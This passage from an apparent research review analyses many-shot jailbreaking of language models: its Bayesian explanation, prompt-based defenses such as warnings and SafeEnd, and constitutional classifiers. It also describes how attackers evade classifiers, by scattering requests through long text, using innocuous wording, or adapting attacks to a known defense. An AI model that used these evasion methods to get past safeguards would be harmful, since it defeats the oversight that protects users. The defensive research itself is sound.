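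They also tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract a component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its output as the prompt. The chat model's behavior got worse after about three sentences, close to the prediction from the fitted values.

In the same measurements, the estimated β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behavior, so each bad sentence becomes stronger evidence. If training raised ln(1/w) from 6 to 30 and β from 4 to 20, the two changes would cancel out, since 6/4 and 30/20 are both 1.5. The conjecture rests on two behaviors in one family of models. The exponents in the 2024 fine-tuning experiments did not rise noticeably, though one might expect them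 to if the effect were general.

The theorem extends to two common safeguards. If the developer samples several answers and shows only the best, the bound grows very little, by the logarithm of the number of samples divided by β. In a real conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker needs more text. Many-shot jailbreaking avoids this because the attacker writes the assistant's turns too.

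The theorem is sound, but it requires the chance of a harmful answer to come from a component that stays bad throughout a long text. It therefore does not show that every model with some chance of a harmful answer can be jailbroken. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer one time in a million, regardless of how many harmful answers came before. Its chance of giving ten in a row is one in 10^60. If it contained a component that always complied, with a weight of even one in a trillion, that chance would be at least one in a trillion. So the model has no such component, and the theorem does not apply to it.

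In the Bayesian account, a developer could get closer to such a model by training on long attacks that end in a refusal. The model would then learn that an assistant may refuse even after many compliant turns. Harmful demonstrations would be about as likely before a refusal as before a harmful answer, so they would no longer be evidence for either. This may be what happened on the three test sets where Ackerman and Panickssery removed the downward slope. But they trained on only up to 65 shots, and the theory doesn't guarantee that demonstrations would stay uninformative in longer attacks.

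Cutting the prior gives lasting protection only if the evidence from each new shot shrinks fast enough to keep the total bounded. If the nth shot adds an amount proportional to 1/√n, or even to 1/n, to the log-odds, the total grows without limit and eventually overcomes any prior. If it adds 0.5/n², the total levels off at about 0.82, and a prior of 1 in 1,000 would rise to only about 0.23% with unlimited shots.

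## Defenses that change the prompt, measured by attack success rate

Most of the defenses discussed so far change the model's weights. Developers can instead add text to each prompt, which is much cheaper than retraining and also works on models they can't retrain. Two such defenses have cut the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking (MSJ) from above 60% to a few percent. But the researchers measured only success rates, so it isn't clear whether these defenses reduce how quickly the attack improves with more examples or only increase the number of examples it needs.

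### Refusals and warnings on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues tested two defenses that change the prompt. In-Context Defense, which other researchers had proposed against shorter attacks, places example refusals before the incoming prompt. The team took 20 harmful questions from outside the test, recorded Claude 2.0's refusals, checked them by hand, and put the same 20 exchanges before every attack.

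Cautionary Warning Defense, which the team devised, puts a warning before the incoming prompt and a shorter one after it. The first tells the model that the question may be a trick and that it is free to refuse, but also that the question may be harmless, so it should consider the intent. The second reminds the model to answer only if doing so doesn't conflict with its principles.

The test used 256 harmful questions and attacks of 8 to 205 shots. At 205 shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defense, 54% with In-Context Defense and 2% with Cautionary Warning Defense. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks. More example refusals in In-Context Defense might have helped against longer attacks, but Anil and colleagues thought it impractical to keep adjusting a defense to the attack's length.

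The drop from 61% to 54% is only about 18 questions. Two independent samples of this size would differ by that much about one time in ten by chance alone. However, the team saw a small reduction at every length, which makes a real effect more likely. The drop to 2% is far too large to be chance.

In the main text, Anil and colleagues say these figures are for the deception category, but in the appendix they describe a test on questions from all categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% here is much closer to the average success rate over all four categories in their main experiment (59.2% at 205 shots) than to the rate for deception alone (72.7%).

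In the experiment where attack success fell from 61% to 2%, every prompt got the same fixed warnings, and no separate classifier model was involved. The announcement is also a little confusing here, because Anil and colleagues attribute the fall to one of the methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt", and a reader could easily conclude that a classifier had caught the attacks.

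### One refusal after the question

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed SafeEnd, a defense that appends the same single refusal demonstration to every prompt, after the user's question. In the demonstration, a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant briefly declines.

The idea comes from Chen and colleagues' account of MSJ as drift, in which harmful demonstrations gradually move a model's activations away from the region where it refuses. They reason that a refusal should move the activations back, so the total shift is roughly the sum of a harmful push and a safe one. They think a single refusal can outweigh many harmful demonstrations because safety training has taught the model to respond to many kinds of harmful requests in much the same way. A refusal would then push strongly in one direction, while the harmful demonstrations push more weakly in scattered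 directions.

This explanation is plausible, but the defense experiments measured attack success, not activations, so they don't test it directly. Chen and colleagues also describe the refusal as shifting the activations at the harmful question, which is incorrect because these models process text from left to right. Text placed after the question can only change activations at later points, including the one where the model starts its answer.

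The table shows the share of MSJ attacks that succeeded on HarmBench requests in what the paper calls a 32-shot test. A perplexity filter blocks text that looks unnatural, and Goal Prioritization generates several candidate answers and ranks them. MTSA and MUSE are trained defenses.

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 39.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 56.5% | 35.5% |
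| In-Context Defense, 10 refusals | 55.0% | 34.0% |
| Goal Prioritization | 52.0% | 31.5% |
| MTSA | 28.0% | 16.5% |
| MUSE | 25.0% | 14.5% |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 3.5% |

SafeEnd also reduced success from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The comparison with training is less impressive than it looks, because MTSA and MUSE train a model against attackers who work toward a harmful request over several turns, not against prompts full of harmful demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but trained it on many-shot attacks, so their model would be a fairer comparison. It responded appropriately to 96% to 100% of 48-shot attacks, which is about as good as SafeEnd, though the requests and judges were different.

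Chen and colleagues also varied the attack from 32 to 256 shots. They report that the attack success rate under SafeEnd stayed stable, at no more than about 4.2% for Llama and 3.5% for Qwen. In two larger commercial-scale models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, it stayed below 2.1% and 2.5%, while the rates without SafeEnd rose to 10.7% and 12.1%.

The undefended rates in the 32-shot table do not match the text on longer attacks. The table lists 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen, but in the text Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 shots, and Qwen climbs from 22.0% to 39.5% as the number of shots grows. The table may give the highest rate at any length, since its figures for SafeEnd also equal the upper limits in the text. If so, the 32-shot label is wrong, and the table doesn't show how well SafeEnd works at 32 shots.

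### Whether the model still answers the real question

SafeEnd ends the prompt with an assistant refusing a different question from the user's. The model then has to return to the user's question, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how it does this. If it treated the conversation as finished, or kept discussing security checks, a judge would mark the response as harmless, and the defense would look effective even though the model had never addressed the request.

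Llama solved 77.8% of a set of school mathematics problems with SafeEnd and 78.1% without it, which is good evidence that SafeEnd doesn't make the model lose track of the problem. Perhaps the model keeps track without help, or perhaps the software repeats the question or puts the refusal inside the user's message. These would be slightly different defenses, so a developer who wanted to copy SafeEnd would need to check the published code.

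SafeEnd also stopped two other attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, which lead a model toward a harmful answer over several turns. Across four models and two sets of requests, it cut their success rate to exactly 0.0% in all 16 tests, from as high as 100%, while a few percent of MSJ attacks still worked. That could be a real success, but the results are uniform enough to make some of the responses worth reading.

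### Why the last position may matter so much

Chen and colleagues tried the same refusal in three places on Llama.

| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the attack | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| In the middle of the attack | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the question | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Adding more refusals at the start lowered the attack success rate far less than moving one to the end. With ten refusals at the start, In-Context Defense had an attack success rate of 55.0% on HarmBench, only three points lower than with one refusal there.

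Position might therefore explain much of the 2024 contrast, since In-Context Defense put all its text before the attack and Cautionary Warning Defense put some after it. But In-Context Defense also used examples, while Cautionary Warning Defense used instructions. Anil and colleagues did not test either warning alone, or refusals at the end, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the contrast came from position and how much from content.

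*PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) provides part of the missing comparison by testing written reminders and refusals, both placed before the attack, on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests for which at least one of three attempts succeeded, so each request accounts for two percentage points.

| Text before the attack | 8 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
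| None | 2% | 48% | 42% |
| Written safety reminder | 0% | 42% | 44% |
| Refusals from the original defense | 2% | 48% | 46% |
| Refusals from the researchers' own data | 10% | 52% | 48% |

Neither kind of text helped much once the attack was working. The reminder did better against short versions of a strengthened attack, whose invented dialogues include some refusals. It cut the attack's success rate from 18% to 4% at 8 shots, but only from 74% to 72% at 64 shots, and at 128 shots the rate rose from 62% to 70%. So a warning at the start can lose its effect as the prompt grows, and the second warning probably accounted for most of the defense's effect on Claude 2.0. The evidence is indirect, because Llama is much smaller than Claude 2.0 and the wording was different.

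A simple Bayesian account explains why 20 refusals at the start do so little, but not why one at the end does so much. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, studied models that read both text and images, and wrote the log-odds of harmful behavior as:

log-odds = prior log-odds + h·a − b·r

Here h is the number of harmful demonstrations and b is the number of harmless ones, while a and r are the average evidence from one demonstration of each kind. If a refusal is as strong as a harmful demonstration, 20 refusals cancel 20 of an attacker's 205 harmful demonstrations, leaving 185. The attacker could restore the original attack by adding 20 more.

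The order of the demonstrations makes no difference in this formula, so the formula can't explain the gap between 58.0% and 4.2%. The model must be giving extra weight to recent text, or treating the refusal as a sign that the conversation has changed. If an assistant that has just refused is likely to refuse again no matter what it did earlier, a final refusal could keep working however long the prompt is. But the refusal could also have a large, fixed effect that enough demonstrations would overcome.

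### The cost to ordinary users

Anil and colleagues left testing how their warnings affect harmless requests to later work. This effect matters because the warnings go into every prompt, and most prompts are not attacks. Results for a similar defense suggest that the effect will depend on the model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares defenses on safe prompts and reports that Self-Reminder, the type of written reminder that Ma and colleagues tested, caused needless refusals at rates that varied greatly between models and datasets. Defenses that use demonstrations usually balanced safety and usefulness better.

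Chen and colleagues did measure these side effects for SafeEnd and found them small. On XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, Llama's rate of needless refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, compared with 28.0% with MUSE. The largest increase in their tests was on a set of everyday questions, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. Scores on seven benchmarks of general ability and long documents fell for all four models, but by no more than 0.7 points. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot query.

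Longer additions may reduce a model's performance more. Zhang and colleagues put eight harmless examples in front of every prompt, and average benchmark scores fell by 1.7 to 3.1 points in three models. They therefore suggest adding examples only when a detector flags a prompt as suspicious.

None of the SafeEnd benchmarks focuses on learning a task from dozens of harmless demonstrations, which is the ability that an MSJ defense is most likely to damage. If the model gives extra weight to the last example it sees, a refusal in that position might hurt performance on a classification task with 50 examples more than on a mathematics problem.

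### What a low success rate can hide

A success rate that stays low up to 205 shots could mean that the defense has flattened the curve, or that the attack now needs more shots than the test included.

The undefended results for Claude 2.0 show how hard it is to tell these apart. Suppose the warnings lower the log-odds of a harmful response by the same amount at every length, as activation steering did in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments. That amount would have to be about 4.3 to cut the average success rate at 205 shots from 59.2% to 2%. The table applies this reduction at other lengths and compares it with a defense that holds success at 2% throughout.

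| Shots | Success with no defense | Harmful responses in 256, constant push | Harmful responses in 256, flat at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.6% | 0 | 5 |
| 64 | 28.7% | 1 | 5 |
| 128 | 46.1% | 3 | 5 |
| 205 | 59.2% | 5 | 5 |
| 2,900 | 96% | 70 | 5 |

The percentages in the first four rows are averages of the measured rates for the four categories. The last row assumes that the log-odds keep rising with each doubling of the shot count at the same rate as between 64 and 205 shots. At the last row's length, which would fill a million-token window, the model with a constant push would give harmful responses 27% of the time. This estimate is rough because it treats an average over many questions as a single probability. Still, both defenses would have kept attack success low at every length that Anil and colleagues tried.

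The two defenses differ by five responses at 8 shots, but the judge's errors could hide that difference. With an error rate of about 2%, the judge might mislabel around five responses in 256. Most of the responses counted in the measured 2% attack success rate could be harmless ones that the judge mislabeled. If so, the true rate could be much lower but rising steeply.

The same problem affects SafeEnd. If it gave Qwen a constant push that left success at 3.5% with 256 shots, the rate at 32 shots would be about 1.5%. That rise would look almost flat on a graph tall enough to show 63.5%. If Qwen's rate was 3.5% at 32 shots, as in the table, and no higher at 256, that would be some evidence against a constant push. The disagreement between the table and the text therefore affects how the result should be interpreted.

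The Llama results are even less informative about the effect of attack length, because the undefended attack peaked at 64 shots. A defense can look stable from 64 to 256 shots if the attack is no longer getting stronger. Ma and colleagues found the same peak. They suggest that small models may be poor at using very long prompts, or that Meta's safety training covered attacks of particular lengths.

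SafeEnd may also do more than undo the effect of the demonstrations. Ma and colleagues found that Llama complied with 26% of HarmBench requests without any demonstrations, partly because a quarter of the requests concern copyright, where models often comply. SafeEnd's 4.2% is far lower. Part of the gap arises because Ma and colleagues allowed three attempts per request, and Chen and colleagues may have used a different selection of requests. If these differences don't fully explain the gap, SafeEnd has made the model more likely to refuse even without an attack, which would raise the curve's starting point but not necessarily flatten the curve.

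In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, input sanitization stopped nearly all attacks with harmful requests at 48 shots, although the NLL curves were still falling.

Neither Anil and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues published NLL curves with their prompt defenses in place, although both could have measured them on at least some models. Since the results of the 2024 training experiments are given only in NLL, readers also can't tell whether training or the warnings worked better.

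The measurement would take more computing power than usual. Each prompt length would need its own pass, because the warning or refusal has to come just before the answer being measured. That seems feasible for a small open model. A tester could then see whether the curve still falls with the added text, and whether neutral text of the same length has any effect.

Even a 2% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can retry, unless the same few questions always succeed and the rest always fail. The published averages don't show whether this happens.

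### Attackers who know about the added text

The texts of both defenses are public, so an attacker could design a prompt around them. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes another prompt defense, distinguishes attackers who don't know a defense exists, those who know it exists, and those who know its exact text. Its experiments cover only the first group.

The tests of Cautionary Warning Defense and SafeEnd have similar limits. Anil and colleagues tested the warnings against ordinary MSJ prompts but not against MSJ combined with a second jailbreak, although they had shown that such combinations make MSJ stronger. Some of the attacks on SafeEnd adapt to the topic or to the model's replies, but Chen and colleagues do not report any designed to overcome the final refusal, and they call for tests with more adaptive attackers.

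Other prompt defenses have done badly in such tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, studied 12 defenses, including one that marks trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after untrusted text. Fixed attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but success rose above 95% when an automated search adapted the attacks to each defense. A third prompt defense, which adds text optimized to prevent jailbreaks, failed against 96% to 98% of adapted attacks.

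Neither the 2024 warnings nor SafeEnd was among the 12, and the attacks were not many-shot prompts. The repeated request is still a useful comparison because it also relies on coming last in the prompt. Like the 2024 warnings, it reminds the model what it should be doing just before it answers, and this did not stop attackers who could experiment.

Such defenses can be even weaker in longer contexts. *MINE* (2026) reports adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in which the attacker hides instructions in text the model is asked to read. Repeating the user's request after that text cut the attack success rate from 90% to 16% in short contexts, but only from 99% to 40% in long ones. A reminder cut it from 90% to 61% in short contexts and made almost no difference in long ones. These attacks use hidden instructions rather than the harmful demonstrations used in MSJ, so the numbers don't carry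 over. They are still a reason to test the warnings and SafeEnd against attacks adapted to the defense and much longer than 256 shots.

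## Evidence from commercial models and deployed safeguards

When Anil and colleagues announced the attack in April 2024, they wrote that fine-tuning had "merely delayed" it and that classifying and modifying prompts had worked better. The one figure they published, a fall in the attack success rate from 61% to 2%, came from modifying prompts, so readers could not use it to judge classification. Anthropic has since published two detailed studies of the classifiers that protect its models. These are the best public evidence on deployed safeguards, but neither reports how the attack success rate changes with the number of shots.

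### How a classifier differs from the model it guards

A classifier is a separate model that reads a prompt, an answer or both, and estimates whether the content is harmful. If its score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. The guarded model tends to continue the pattern in an MSJ prompt, but the classifier has a different task, so a pattern that changes the model's answer doesn't necessarily change the classification.

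For an attack to succeed, the model has to comply and the classifier has to miss the harmful answer:

P(success) = P(model complies | *n* shots) × m

Here m is the miss rate, the share of harmful answers that the classifier lets through. Taking negative logarithms gives:

−ln P(success) = −ln P(model complies | *n* shots) − ln m

If the classifier's miss rate m is the same at every prompt length, it adds a floor of −ln m to the negative log-probability of a successful attack, which adding shots cannot remove. With a miss rate of 1%, the floor is 4.6, and at most 1% of attacks succeed even if the model always complies. The floor applies to every harmful answer, so it also avoids the problem with measuring one exact wording.

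The miss rate might change with the length of the attack, though. If a classifier checks only the answer, extra shots can affect it only by changing how the model writes. A classifier that checks the prompt has more harmful text to detect in a longer attack, but it is usually a language model itself and may become less reliable over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Constitutional Classifiers

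Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, combined an input classifier with an output classifier. They started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the system should allow and block. They had a model without safety training use the rules to write harmful and harmless examples, then made more by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

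They first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people attacked it for more than 3,000 hours in total, with up to $15,000 on offer for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. Nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

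An improved version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, was far more practical. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to below 5%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs. These rates imply the classifiers missed at most about 6% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If that held at every prompt length, the floor would be about 2.8, which is useful but low against an attacker who can retry.

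Many-shot attacks were probably among the automated attempts, because Sharma and colleagues built these partly from published jailbreaks and list the 2024 MSJ paper as a source. They report a single success rate for all the attacks together. They state that the output classifier mitigates MSJ, and report that no successful attack on the prototype used MSJ. That is encouraging, but they don't say how many people tried MSJ, and a system that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic should stop most blunt attacks.

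### The 2026 successors

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could get past the input classifier by scattering the pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text. They could also get past a classifier that read only the output by having the model answer in innocent-looking language.

The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This needed more compute, so they next put a lighter classifier in front of it that passed on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the guarded model's activations. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

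The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious flaws found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
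| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is impressive, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the last system received far fewer attack queries than the first. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 serious flaws on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards between campaigns. Experts outside the bounty program found jailbreaks for the two-stage system that worked across all the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

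Cunningham and colleagues do not mention many-shot attacks. They compared the probe with other classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack campaigns, truncating each to at most 20,000 tokens. At 340 tokens per shot, an exchange of that length can hold only about 59 shots.

The new design may also depend more on prompt length than the old one. Unlike an output-only classifier, the exchange classifier processes the attacker's demonstrations. The probe uses the guarded model's activations, and Chen and colleagues found that harmful demonstrations push these toward the region of harmless prompts. If the same shift lowered the probe's score, the system would never call the second classifier. This may not happen, because the probe uses every layer and keeps scoring while the model writes its answer, but a test with hundreds of shots could check.

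Another limit is the subject matter. Classifiers trained to detect weapons information won't stop MSJ from making a model insult users.

### What recent system cards measure

When developers release major models, they publish system cards that describe the models' abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards for high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Testing both configurations on many-shot prompts could show directly how much protection the safeguards add at each prompt length.

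Users notice these safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions with the earlier Fable 5 involved no fallback, so the user got essentially the full performance of Mythos 5. Up to 5% of sessions were affected, far above the 0.05% of queries in the classifier study, although a session can contain many queries and Fable's safeguards also cover cybersecurity.

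OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of jailbreak test, both run without the classifiers that protect the model in production. One measures the share of a fixed set of difficult prompts that the model refused. The other uses attackers that adapt over several turns and measures the chance that the model withstands all of a given number of attempts. OpenAI describes the model as more robust than its predecessor, "including across longer trajectories". Neither test varies the number of demonstrations in a prompt, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's robustness training changed the intercept or the exponent.

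Anthropic has also reported how the success rate of prompt injection changes with the number of attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt in a test where the model operated a graphical interface. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

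If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, almost every attack would have succeeded, so some cases are probably much harder to break than others, as with repeated-sampling jailbreaks. The same could be true of a classifier's misses, and an average miss rate would then understate the risk for some requests and overstate it for others. But a curve over attempts does not show the effect of adding more demonstrations to each attempt.

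### Whether more reasoning flattens the curve

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from several attacks, including MSJ. They did not train the models to resist the attacks.

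Most of the many-shot tests used mathematics. The model received a problem along with a marked block of text that it was supposed to ignore. The attacker filled the block with examples of wrong answers, such as the correct answer plus one. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed attack length, the success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned for longer.

A higher intercept could also produce this result, so it does not show that reasoning flattens the curve. Suppose each increase in reasoning doubles C, the height of the curve, and leaves the exponent at 0.5. Success at 100 shots then approaches zero as reasoning grows, but the attacker can cancel each doubling by using four times as many shots. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to hold the amount of reasoning fixed and keep lengthening the attack. Longer attacks worked better, which suggests that demonstrations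 still had some effect, at least at the lower levels of reasoning.

The mathematics results may also not carry over to harmful requests. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of such requests, and up to 25% of the time after the researchers reworded the requests. More reasoning brought no clear improvement. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since many of the requests have an acceptable general answer and it is hard to say where a violation starts. That is plausible, but the mathematics prompts also specified exactly which text to ignore, which an ordinary MSJ prompt does not do.

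Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. In tests with 64 shots, the researchers added text that discouraged the model from thinking for long, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to this than o1-preview. A developer could at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

Measuring the exponent is harder for such models. The probability of a harmful answer is now an average over all the chains of reasoning that the model might write first:

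P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning)

When a model reasons before answering, a tester can't measure the probability of a harmful answer from a single pass over the prompt, as Anil and colleagues did for models that answer at once. The tester has to sample many chains of thought at each number of shots, and rare harmful answers are hard to detect by sampling.

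### Length or content

Each shot adds a harmful demonstration but also makes the prompt longer. If length alone weakens a model's safety training, part of the measured exponent comes from length rather than learning from the demonstrations.

Kim and colleagues separated the two by using shots of different sizes. The table gives success rates for prompts that all opened with an instruction to drop the usual safeguards and contained 128 harmful shots.

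| Approximate prompt length | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2% | 68% |
| 32,000 tokens | 4% | 4% |
| 128,000 tokens | 92% | 88% |

For Qwen, the number of shots made little difference until the prompt was very long. With shots of about 250 tokens, its rate was 7% at 64,000 tokens and 87% at 128,000. If we treat these rates as probabilities, the implied exponent is above 4, much steeper than the power laws in the earlier experiments. The model seems to have broken down near the end of its context window rather than learned gradually. Llama's results are too erratic to fit either explanation.

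Content also mattered in Kim and colleagues' data, although they conclude that length matters most. With 512 shots of about the same total length, attacks on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 85% of the time when the shots were harmful and 33% when they were harmless. With 8 shots the order reversed, to 4% for harmful shots and 90% for harmless ones. Training could explain this reversal, since Meta had reported fine-tuning Llama 3.1 to defend it against MSJ. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful shots before instruction tuning and more vulnerable to harmless ones afterward.

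The one commercial model in the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off, fits the length explanation poorly. The attack succeeded 31% of the time with 512 varied harmful shots, 3% with one harmless exchange repeated 512 times, and 0.8% with one harmful exchange repeated 512 times. Neither length nor harmfulness alone broke the model, so variety may have been what mattered. The success rate for varied harmful shots also peaked at 46% with just 4 shots and did not rise steadily after that.

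Other evidence points to a length effect in some models. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that as more harmless, relevant text surrounds a request, refusals drop sharply, much faster than the models' general abilities decline. Adding this text raised attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 23.7% to 58.8%. An input classifier that looks for harmful demonstrations would find none in such a prompt, though an output classifier could still catch the answer.

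A simple formula shows what a length effect would do to the exponent. Suppose the NLL depends on both the number of shots and the prompt length L:

NLL = C·n^(−α)·L^(−β)

In an ordinary test, every shot has about the same length, so L is proportional to *n* and the fitted exponent is α + β. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the tester measures 0.4. A defense that made the model ignore the demonstrations would lower the exponent to 0.1, and might look like a partial failure. To estimate α and β separately, a tester can vary the length of the shots, as Kim and colleagues did, but measure NLL instead.

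They chose success rates instead, partly because NLL usually falls as a prompt gets longer. In one of their tests, the NLL for Llama-3.1-8B fell steadily while the success rate stayed close to zero, so a fall in NLL doesn't necessarily mean an attack has succeeded. But a power law predicts the same pattern before an attack starts to work, so this result isn't a reason to abandon NLL. Testing harmless filler as well would deal with their main objection.

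### How much delay a current model needs

A million-token context window is about 14 times as long as the longest 2024 attacks with dangerous requests. Even the longest prompts in the study by Kim and colleagues would fill only about an eighth of it.

The number of shots that fit also depends on their length. The shortest set in that study averaged about 64 tokens per shot, compared with 340 in the 2024 experiments. For an attack that works at 64 shots, the table shows how much C would have to increase to make the attack too long for the window. It uses the threshold formula with no floor.

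| Context window | Tokens per shot | Shots that fit | Increase needed if α = 0.05 | Increase needed if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 | 340 | 750 | 13% | 3.4-fold |
| 1 million | 340 | 2,900 | 21% | 6.7-fold |
| 1 million | 64 | 15,600 | 32% | 16-fold |

These increases are achievable for long answers with shallow slopes. Targeted training in 2024 raised one of the NLL curves by up to a quarter, which would be enough for the first two rows. Short answers with steep slopes would need a far larger change. The calculation assumes that shorter shots are as persuasive as longer ones and that very long prompts do no damage of their own. Both assumptions are doubtful.

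A developer that runs its own model can add a classifier and rely less on delay. The developer of a downloadable model can't count on a classifier, because whoever runs the model decides whether to use one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, an open-weight model, has a context window of up to 256,000 tokens, more than three times the length of the longest 2024 attacks on dangerous requests. Google can protect it only through the weights, and fine-tuning can remove that protection.
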